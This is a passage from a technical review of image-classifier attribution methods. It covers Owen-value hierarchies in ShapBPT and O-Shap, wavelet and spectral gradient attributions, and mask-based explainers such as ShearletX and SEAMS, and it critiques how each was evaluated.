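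1. The dog alone scores 6 and the background alone scores 0. The dog adds 6 when it arrives first and 12 when it arrives second, so it gets 9. The background adds 0 or 6, so it gets 3.
2. With the background hidden, the head adds 4 whether or not the body is visible. With the background visible, it adds 4 without the body and 10 with it. The average of the four numbers is 5.5, which leaves 3.5 for the body.
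3. The grass adds 6 when the whole dog is visible and the sky is either hidden or visible. It adds nothing when the dog is hidden. Its average is 3, and the sky gets 0.

The first split took two evaluations, one for the dog alone and one for the background alone. The next level took eight, because ShapBPT split each of the two regions in two contexts, with two evaluations per split. It never evaluated combinations such as the head with the grass but without the sky.

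The result depends on the tree. If the dog's coat matched the grass, the colour formula might put the body with the grass and the head with the sky:

| Region | Shapley value | Owen value, dog and background | Owen value, body with grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Body | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Grass | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns use the same classifier and scores, and both trees are fully split, but the grass gets twice as much credit in one tree as in the other. A different background colour could therefore change the attributions even if the classifier combined the regions in the same way.

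*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, by Zheng, Deng and Zhang, describes a conflict between a group's attribution and the sum of its members' attributions, which the table also illustrates. The head and body have Shapley values of 6 and 4, which add up to 10, but the dog gets 9 if it counts as one feature. Owen values avoid this conflict within a given tree, because the values of a region's parts always add up to the region's value, but the tree itself has to be chosen some other way.

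### Spending the evaluations

Each further level of a balanced tree has twice as many regions, and each region appears in twice as many contexts, so the cost of a level is four times that of the one before. Splitting every region down to depth $d$ takes

$$2 + 8 + 32 + \dots = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(4^d - 1)$$

evaluations. Five levels take 682 evaluations and produce only 32 regions. Reaching the single pixels of a 224 × 224 image would take about 16 levels and 2.9 billion evaluations.

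ShapBPT therefore splits regions until it has used up a fixed budget of evaluations. At each step it splits the region with the largest total value, which takes two evaluations per context. A tree that follows the outlines should isolate an object in fewer splits than a tree of rectangles, which is the main reason to expect better maps from the same budget.

### Results on seven tasks

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT against rectangular splits and LIME, giving each method 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. LIME had one superpixel for every five evaluations. They also included Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and three other gradient-based methods where these could run. The seven tasks covered ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and two transformers, object detection, facial attributes, defects in hazelnuts, and an artificial model described below.

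Two of the four scores are insertion and deletion tests, which depend on the model's response. ShapBPT did better on both than the other methods, on average across the tasks. It already outperformed most competitors with 100 evaluations. On the ResNet-50, however, rectangular splits scored slightly better on insertion, while ShapBPT scored better on deletion.

Comparing ShapBPT with rectangular splits is more informative than comparing it with gradient methods. These tests hide pixels, which gives ShapBPT, RISE, MoXI and the rectangular splits an advantage over gradient methods because they also work by hiding pixels.

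The other two scores measure overlap with object outlines as the shared area divided by the combined area. One uses the best threshold for each map, and the other averages over all thresholds. ShapBPT's lead was clearer on these scores, and on the ResNet-50 only Grad-CAM came close.

Overlap with an object's outline is weaker evidence of faithfulness. If a network recognises dogs by their heads, and the head is a fifth of the dog, a faithful map scores only 0.2, while a map of the whole dog scores 1. Rashid and colleagues argue that such mismatches don't bias the comparison because all methods are scored against the same outlines. But a method whose regions follow the edges in the picture is more likely to highlight complete objects, which raises its score even when the network uses only part of the object.

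The artificial model was meant to solve this problem. Its output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so the outline is the correct answer by definition. ShapBPT did better than rectangles at all three budgets, and in a further test with up to 2,000 evaluations, the rectangles needed a much larger budget to do as well. However, pixels don't interact in this model, so any completely split tree would give the right answer, and the only errors come from regions that cross the outline and haven't been fully split. The experiment confirms that the tree finds outlines quickly, but it can't show how the tree affects attributions when regions interact, as the head, body and grass do.

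In the preference study, 20 graduate students ranked four maps for each of four photographs by how well the maps helped them understand the prediction. The students had a technical background in machine learning but no detailed knowledge of attribution methods.

| Map | Ranked first | Average rank | p-value for the difference from ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 | |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 | 0.079 |
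| LIME | 10% | 2.56 | 0.092 |
| Rectangular splits | 6% | 3.24 | below 0.001 |

Only the lead over rectangular splits is significant at the 5% level. The students said they liked ShapBPT's maps because they were crisp and had little noise, which is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

### A tree built partly from the classifier's scores

O-Shap also computes Owen values, but it uses the classifier to build the tree. An edge detector first divides the image into segments. O-Shap then runs the classifier on each segment alone, with the rest of the image replaced by a mean value, and merges neighbouring segments whose scores are similar.

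Zhou and colleagues want the tree to satisfy a condition called the positive T-property: if the classifier recognises a class in one segment, it must also recognise that class in every larger segment that contains the first. For example, a segment with a dog's face should keep the label "dog" when it becomes part of a larger segment. They point out that rectangles can violate this condition by joining the face to unrelated background.

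The paper's proof that O-Shap's trees satisfy the condition assumes that a merged segment scores about the average of its parts. The edge score $|x_1 - x_2|$ is a counterexample. If both pixels are 0.5 and the baseline is black, each pixel scores 0.5 alone. O-Shap would merge them because their scores are identical, but together they score 0. The proof fails when pixels interact, which is when the choice of groups matters most.

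It is also doubtful whether a tree needs this property. The Owen formula works for any tree, and its values always add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full image and the baseline. A classifier may lose confidence when more of the image becomes visible, as the ResNet-50 did when flames were added to a partly visible stove. A violation of the T-property can therefore reflect the classifier's behavior rather than a fault in the segmentation.

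On ImageNet photographs, O-Shap's maps had an average overlap of 0.34 with object outlines, compared with 0.28 for SHAP and 0.22 for h-SHAP, an earlier method that also splits images into rectangles. O-Shap scored lower than SHAP on agreement with bounding boxes, at 0.47 compared with 0.61. Zhou and colleagues list a test based on changing pixels among their measures but do not include it in their results table. They compared their segments with SLIC superpixels only on example images and did not include ShapBPT, so it is unclear whether the classifier-based tree makes the maps more faithful.

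### Choosing superpixels from a finished map

Grouping can also help after an attribution method has run. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, start with an ordinary attribution map and keep only the part of the image whose scores exceed a threshold. They aim for a small region from which the classifier still predicts the original class.

They set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a separate set of images for calibration:

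1. For each calibration image, find the highest threshold at which the remaining pixels still produce the original class.
2. Choose a common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of, say, 95% of these images.
3. Apply the common threshold to new images.

The superpixel version of the method keeps a whole superpixel if enough of its pixels exceed the threshold. The researchers compared two pixel-based and two superpixel-based measures, using ResNet-50, five attribution methods and six datasets. At high confidence levels, the superpixel measures produced smaller regions. The share of images that kept their original class was also closer to the chosen confidence level.

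The statistical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the result contains a set of pixels that is enough for the original class. The common threshold is usually lower than an image's own threshold, so it keeps additional pixels, and these could change the class again. For example, they could include a contextual distractor, which lowers the class score when enough of the object is visible. The measured success rates are therefore important evidence beyond the guarantee.

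Superpixels may have an advantage because the network recognises connected regions more easily than isolated pixels on a blank background. Both versions start from the same map, so the advantage doesn't mean that the attributions inside the superpixels are more accurate. Comparing randomly selected superpixels with random pixels covering the same area could separate the two explanations.

### A faint mark in a uniform sky

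ShapBPT builds its tree from the image alone, so the tree for a given photograph is the same for every classifier. Even an untrained network's map would be made of regions that follow the outlines in the photograph. The classifier determines the values of the regions and which ones ShapBPT splits, but sharp borders around a dog are not evidence that the network distinguishes the dog from its background.

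The tree's central assumption is that pixels of similar colour have similar attributions. This assumption fails if a network relies on a small, faint cue in a uniform area. Suppose an even grey sky fills a quarter of a 128 × 128 photograph, or 4,096 pixels, and forms one region two levels below the root. A 16-pixel mark in the sky, barely lighter than its surroundings, raises the logit by 8. If ShapBPT does not split this region further, the sky gets the correct total of 8, but each of its pixels gets about 0.002. The map shows an evenly coloured sky, and a reader might conclude that the network uses the sky as a whole.

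Further splitting can reveal the mark. When a split leaves the mark entirely in one half, that half gets the full 8 and the other gets 0. Following a single region down to depth $d$ takes $2(2^d - 1)$ evaluations if ShapBPT splits it in every context. The table shows the smallest region to which the available budget can narrow the mark, assuming every split halves the area and no other region uses any evaluations.

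| Evaluations | Splitting the largest value first | Splitting all regions level by level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 512 pixels | 2,048 pixels |
| 500 | 128 pixels | 1,024 pixels |
| 1,000 | 64 pixels | 512 pixels |

With 1,000 evaluations, the score is still spread over an area four times the size of the mark. Narrowing it to 16 pixels would take 2,046 evaluations. In a real photograph, some of the evaluations would go to other regions, and some splits might cut through the mark, since its colour hardly affects the tree.

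The last column matters because the ShapBPT paper gives two different rules for choosing which region to split next. The main text describes splitting the region with the largest value, but the pseudo-code uses the highest weight. That weight halves at each level regardless of the classifier's output, so a program that followed the pseudo-code literally would split the whole tree level by level.

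A dark mark would be much easier to find. Like the bird in the earlier example, it would have a large colour distance from the sky, so the tree would merge it late and a few splits from the root could isolate it. The tree has no clear advantage over rectangles for the faint mark, because the mark's colour is too close to the sky's to guide the mergers.

Larger budgets don't help if the effects inside a region cancel out. Suppose the sky also contains a second faint mark that lowers the logit by 8. The total for the sky is then 0, so ShapBPT would split any region with a positive value first, and both marks could stay hidden. A region with a strongly negative total would rank even lower if the program uses signed values, as the paper's text describes. Ranking regions by absolute value would give strongly negative regions a high priority, but it would not help with effects that cancel out.

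O-Shap might do better with a faint mark that scores highly by itself, because it would not merge the mark with a part of the sky that scores near zero. But its edge detector would first have to find the mark's border. O-Shap could also miss a mark that affects the score only when the dog is visible, because that mark scores nothing when O-Shap shows it alone.

None of the seven tasks tests this situation directly. The closest is the hazelnut task, where ShapBPT located small defects well, but cracks and cuts are usually visible as changes in colour. A better test would train a network to rely on a faint mark in a known position and record how many evaluations each tree needs to find the mark.

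According to ShapBPT's *Theory and intuition*, the software can use either the colour-based tree or rectangular splits. Comparing the two gives a partial check for ordinary photographs. If an area gets a similar total from both, the result is less likely to depend on the tree. An outline that appears only with the colour-based tree may come from the photograph alone, or it may be a real boundary that the rectangles were too coarse to show.

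## Attribution in wavelets and with smooth masks

ShapBPT treats a region of pixels as one feature. A wavelet coefficient also covers several neighbouring pixels, but it measures a pattern in them, such as how much brighter the left half of a small block is than the right half. Each feature therefore includes some spatial context before the classifier runs. Other methods keep separate pixels and search for a small part of the image that preserves the classifier's output, often with a penalty against scattered results. The coherence of the resulting attribution maps can come from the classifier, the coordinates (pixels, wavelets or something else) or the penalty. Separating these effects requires changing one of the three while keeping the others fixed.

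### Four pixels in wavelet form

The simplest wavelet transform, named after Alfréd Haar, replaces each pair of pixels with their average and half their difference. Take a row of four pixels with the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3:

1. The two pairs have averages of 0.7 and 0.2 and half-differences of 0.1 and −0.1.
2. Treating the two averages as a new pair gives an overall average of 0.45 and a half-difference of 0.25.

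The four coefficients are 0.45 for the overall brightness, 0.25 for the coarse difference between the halves, and 0.1 and −0.1 for the fine differences within each half. They contain the same information as the pixels, so the first pixel, for example, is 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.8. For an image, the transform works along both rows and columns, so each level has horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences. The patterns double in width from one level to the next.

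These coordinates suit the edge score $|x_1 - x_2|$. If $d$ is half the difference between the two pixels, the score is $2|d|$ and does not depend on their average. Integrated Gradients then assigns the whole 0.3 to $d$, whether the mid-grey pixel has a dark or a bright neighbour. Black and white baselines give the same result because $d$ is zero in any uniform image.

This works only if the edge lies inside a pair. The edge between the second and third pixels of the row has a score of 0.5. Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to the coarse difference, and −0.1 and 0.1 to the two fine differences. Moving an edge by one pixel can therefore turn a fine feature into a mostly coarse one, even if the classifier treats both edges alike.

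### Gradients on coefficients

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, introduced the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which computes gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients $z_k$ instead of pixels $x_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z_k}$$

In the four-pixel row, the gradient for the coarse difference is the sum of the first two pixel gradients minus the sum of the last two. The wavelet gradients rearrange the pixel gradients, so they add no information about the classifier.

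Raw gradients fluctuate sharply at fine scales, and WAM has two ways to steady them. The smoothed version averages the gradients over copies of the image with added noise. The integrated version applies Integrated Gradients to the coefficients:

$$a_k = (z_k - z'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(W^{-1}(z' + \alpha(z - z'))\big)}{\partial z_k}\,d\alpha$$

Here $W^{-1}$ turns coefficients back into an image and $z'$ is the baseline. Halving every coefficient halves every pixel, so with a baseline of zero the classifier runs on the same images as in ordinary Integrated Gradients. The two methods differ only in how they divide the total score, so if the integrated WAM map is more coherent than the pixel map, the improvement comes from the wavelets.

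The attributions still add up to the change in the score. Kasmi and colleagues guarantee this only for smooth wavelets, excluding Haar wavelets, but the restriction seems unnecessary because the inverse Haar transform is also linear in the coefficients.

Wavelet attribution has the benefit of giving a separate map for each scale. In a photograph of an elephant, WAM highlighted the trunk and ears and separated their fine texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges. It highlighted no fine detail in the background. A pixel map has one number for each place, so it can't separate the texture of an ear from its outline. Removing only the fine coefficients on the ears would show whether the elephant score depends on them.

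The distribution of attribution across scales can also suggest why a classifier fails. One network detected a solar panel in a noisy aerial photograph but missed the same panel in a cleaner one. For the noisy photograph, much of the attribution was at the finest scale, where most of the noise was, so the network may have relied on the noise. Adding similar noise to the cleaner photograph would test this.

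WAM's predecessor, the Wavelet Scale Attribution Method (WCAM), hides parts of the wavelet transform instead of using gradients. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) divided the transform into a 28 × 28 grid, weakened random combinations of cells and ran the classifier on the reconstructed images. A cell's attribution is its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the class score that involves the cell, alone or in interaction with others. In an image of a fox, the ear mattered as fur at a scale of 1 to 2 pixels and as a shape at 2 to 4 pixels. The hind leg mattered only as a shape, at 4 to 8 pixels.

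Danese and colleagues combine regions and wavelets for very large images. Their method, WaFR, hides regions and splits the promising ones further. To rank the regions that this search leaves unresolved, it then fits a combination of a few Haar wavelets to the classifier's responses. Block-shaped structures in those regions may come partly from the wavelets.

### Scores for wavelet maps

Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet, a ConvNeXt, an EfficientNet and a DeiT transformer. The table shows averages over the four networks. The last column, μ-Fidelity, is the correlation between the total attribution of random sets of features and the drop in class probability when those sets are removed.

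| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.214 | 0.189 | 0.025 | 0.179 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| WAM, smoothed | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| WAM, integrated | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |

WAM has a large lead in the first three columns, but the comparison is doubtful because the tests for WAM add and remove wavelet coefficients, whereas pixel methods rank pixels. Unlike a few pixels, a few coarse coefficients make a blurred but recognisable picture. The most useful control would be to rank coefficients from coarse to fine without using the classifier, which might also score well. WAM has no such lead on μ-Fidelity.

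Results for WCAM support the same conclusion. Its μ-Fidelity on a ResNet-50 was 0.191, but fell to −0.037 when Kasmi and colleagues added up the scales to get an ordinary map of the image. They say the first score is higher because WCAM can show that coarse scales are essential.

The pixel methods also did suspiciously badly. Integrated Gradients had nearly equal insertion and deletion areas on every network, as a random order would. Kim and colleagues measured an insertion area of 0.256 and a deletion area of 0.097 for it on a ResNet-18.

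In another check, the insertion and deletion scores were identical to eight decimal places for three families of wavelets. Kasmi and colleagues explain this by saying that every family reconstructs the same image. That is true when all the coefficients are kept, but keeping a tenth of the Haar coefficients normally gives a different image from keeping a tenth of a smoother wavelet's coefficients. It seems more likely that the choice of wavelet had no effect on the images used in this test.

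WAM's maps depend on the classifier. As the researchers replaced more of a ResNet-18's weights with random ones, the maps became less like the original. The integrated version changed less than the smoothed one. The researchers' explanation is that even untrained networks tend to favour coarse patterns. A large attribution at coarse scales is therefore weak evidence of something the network has learned, unless it is larger than in an untrained copy.

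### From coarse to fine

Spectral Integrated Gradients, by Kim and colleagues, assigns attributions to pixels but changes the path from the baseline to the image. Ordinary Integrated Gradients brightens the whole image at the same rate, so fine detail and noise are present from the start. The spectral version adds broad structures first.

It finds these structures by singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between image and baseline as a sum of patterns $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so unlike a wavelet it can extend over the whole image. Its strength is $\sigma_i$, and in photographs the strongest patterns tend to be coarse. The path is

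$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The factor $\phi_i$ rises from 0 to 1 over a window that starts at $0.6\,(1 - \sigma_i/\sigma_1)$ and is 0.4 wide. The strongest pattern enters between $\alpha = 0$ and 0.4, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between about 0.6 and 1. At every step, the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel and adds up the results, and the total still equals the change in the score.

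The new path had the largest difference between insertion and deletion in seven of the nine pairings of three datasets with three convolutional networks. The researchers also tried other ways of going from coarse to fine. The table shows averages over the nine pairings.

| Path | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| Cosine waves, coarse to fine | 0.273 |
| Straight line (Integrated Gradients) | 0.288 |
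| Wavelets, coarse to fine | 0.335 |
| Laplacian pyramid (blurred copies and their differences) | 0.351 |
| Gradual removal of a blur (Blur Integrated Gradients) | 0.390 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.405 |

The cosine path goes from coarse to fine but did slightly worse than the straight line, so that order alone is not enough. Kim and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from patterns adapted to each image. However, the blur path uses the same operation on every image and came close to the best result, though it starts from a blurred image rather than a black one.

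The difference between the spectral path and the straight line depends heavily on the baseline. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the spectral path scored 0.345 and the straight line 0.156 from a black baseline. From a blurred copy of the image, they scored 0.314 and 0.304. Once the baseline contains the coarse structures, the order in which the remaining detail is added hardly affects the score on this test.

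The researchers note that their path is optimal only in how well it approximates the image at each stage, which doesn't make the attributions faithful. The maps look cleaner and more connected than those of Integrated Gradients, but the path depends only on the image and baseline, so it would be the same for an untrained network. Computing maps for an untrained network would show how much of this coherence comes from the path.

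### Masks that draw their own edges

Like ReX, methods that optimise a mask look for a small part of the image that preserves the output. They adjust a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. In the notation of Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, the basic objective, introduced by Fong and Vedaldi in 2017, is

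$$\max_m \; \mathbb{E}_u\big[\Phi_c(x \odot m + (1-m)\odot u)\big] - \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $\Phi_c$ is the class probability, $u$ is a random filling such as noise, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The last term penalises the sum of the mask values so that the mask keeps as little of the image as possible.

Without further restrictions, the mask can create the evidence it is meant to locate. For example, if four pixels in a row are all 0.5, a mask of 1, 1, 0, 0 changes them to 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, which adds an edge in the middle. In a photograph of a barn, edges created by an unrestricted mask formed an artificial barn. The network classified the masked image correctly, but the artificial barn didn't explain the network's response to the original photograph.

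The usual remedy is to force the mask to be smooth, for example by optimising it at low resolution. A smooth mask creates almost no false edges, but its coherence comes from the smoothness constraint. It also can't separate a fine pattern from its surroundings, so in a photograph of a child playing a harp, it keeps parts of the child along with the strings.

### ShearletX

ShearletX avoids a smoothness penalty by putting the mask on shearlet coefficients. Shearlets resemble wavelets but are elongated and come in many orientations, so a few of them can describe a long, slanted edge. If $D$ is the shearlet transform, the objective is

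$$\max_m \; \mathbb{E}_u\big[\Phi_c\big(D^{-1}(m \odot D(x) + (1-m)\odot u)\big)\big] - \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 - \lambda_2 \lVert D^{-1}(m \odot D(x)) \rVert_1$$

The first penalty limits the number of coefficients. The second limits the total brightness of the resulting picture, which removes blurry areas that aren't needed to predict the class. The explanation is the picture $D^{-1}(m \odot D(x))$, without the noise.

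Kolek and colleagues prove that this kind of mask can't create new edges in an image with unlimited resolution. Away from edges, shearlet coefficients shrink very quickly as the scale gets finer. Multiplying them by numbers between 0 and 1 can't make them shrink more slowly, so no new edge appears. They prove a similar result for wavelets.

A digital image has a finest scale, so the guarantee holds only approximately. Haar wavelets give a simple exception. The row 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 has one edge, between the third and fourth pixels. Removing the fine difference in the second pair leaves 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, which has an edge between the second and third pixels, where the original row had none.

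To see how often this matters, the researchers ran an edge detector on 500 ImageNet photographs and their explanations. Their hallucination score is the number of edge pixels that appeared only in the explanation, divided by the number in the original photograph. The score was extremely high for unrestricted pixel masks and close to zero for smooth masks. ShearletX and its wavelet version, WaveletX, scored somewhat higher than smooth masks but had far fewer extreme cases than unrestricted masks.

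This is good evidence that the choice of coordinates matters. Unrestricted pixel masks also have a penalty on the number of features, so the large drop in false edges probably comes mostly from replacing pixels with wavelets or shearlets. However, only the wavelet and shearlet masks have the brightness penalty, which may also contribute to the drop. Adding that penalty to the pixel masks would separate the two effects.

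A second measure divides the share of the class probability that a mask preserves by the share of the image's information that it keeps. ShearletX scored higher than smooth masks and WaveletX on three versions of this measure. But the ratio rewards very sparse masks. A mask that preserves half of the probability with 1% of the information scores 50, while one that preserves all of the probability with 10% scores 10. ShearletX is also optimised for something close to this ratio, while smooth masks with a fixed area are not.

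For the harp image, ShearletX kept the instrument but not the child, so the network apparently doesn't need a player to recognise a harp. Its explanations of mistakes are harder to judge. When a network classified some clothes hangers as a crab, Kolek and colleagues could see the crab in the picture ShearletX produced. But ShearletX had searched for coefficients that produce that class, and the same search could be run for a class the network did not predict, such as "lobster". If it produced an equally convincing lobster, the crab picture would do little to explain the original mistake.

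ShearletX took 54 seconds per image on a small network, compared with 8 for WaveletX, 12 for a smooth mask and 0.3 for Integrated Gradients.

### SEAMS

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, obtain compact masks on ordinary pixels without an explicit smoothness penalty. Their method, SEAMS, gives each pixel a positive number $u_i$ and sets the mask to

$$M_i = \min\Big(1,\; \alpha\,\frac{u_i}{\bar u}\Big)$$

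where $\bar u$ is the average and $\alpha$ is a budget. With a budget of 0.02, a pixel needs 50 times the average to be fully visible, so pixels compete and most end up close to 0 or 1. The method adjusts the numbers and the budget to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde x)) - g(x)\big\rVert^2 + 2\alpha$$

Here $g$ is the output to preserve, which can be a class probability, the class token or all the patch tokens. The image $\tilde x$ shows the selected pixels and replaces the rest with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, mixed with a little of a strongly distorted copy. The operation $\mathcal{A}$ randomly crops, rotates, blurs and recolours this image before the network processes it.

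These random changes may implicitly penalise scattered masks. Blurring or resizing an image mixes an isolated pixel with its neighbours but leaves the inside of a larger patch mostly intact. In their main tests, the researchers also took the median of three masks for each photograph, which removes pixels selected only once. Running SEAMS without these steps would show how much they contribute to the coherence of its masks.

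The class probability also depends on the blurred filling. Over ten photographs, it averaged 0.93 with the blur but 0.68 when grey replaced it. For a coucal, a kind of bird, it fell from 1.00 to 0.26. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe the masks as sufficient only in combination with the filling, a blurred version of the context that the mask doesn't show.

SEAMS did well on tests that keep its top-ranked pixels. With 10% of the pixels visible and the rest filled in by ROAD's averaging, a ViT-B/16 gave the class an average probability of 74.2% for SEAMS and 56.4% for DAVE, the next best method. SEAMS came fourth on the same network when the test removed the top-ranked pixels first. One likely reason is that SEAMS may select a single strawberry from a basket, and removing it leaves the others visible.

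An additional experiment with two smaller networks included simple controls. The table shows the average class probability with 10% of the pixels visible.

| Pixels kept | Tested on ViT-S/16 | Tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS mask for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Integrated Gradients for the tested network | 28.3% | 47.1% |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |
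| Box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

Random pixels did surprisingly well because ROAD can reconstruct much of a photograph from evenly scattered samples. Song and colleagues found that tests that *remove* the top pixels tend to favour blurry maps, but this test favours scattered pixels. A fairer control would move each SEAMS mask to another part of the photograph without changing its area or shape.

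The ViT also did as well with the ConvNeXt's masks as with its own, even though the masks differed. For the class probability, masks from two runs on the ViT had an average correlation of 0.84, while masks for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.27. A photograph can contain several sufficient sets of pixels, so this test doesn't show that a mask identifies the pixels a particular network relies on.

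Masks for a trained network and one with random weights had a correlation of 0.28, about the same as masks for the two trained networks. Some of this similarity may come from the photograph and the search procedure. But the most strongly selected areas shared 4% of their combined area, compared with 13% for the two trained networks.

Changing only the class is clearer evidence that the classifier determines where the mask lies. For one photograph of a sundae, with the network and penalty unchanged, the mask for "ice cream" covered the white scoop and the mask for "chocolate sauce" covered the brown drizzle. Both masks were compact, so the example doesn't explain why SEAMS selects connected areas. Measuring how connected the random networks' masks are would help to explain this.
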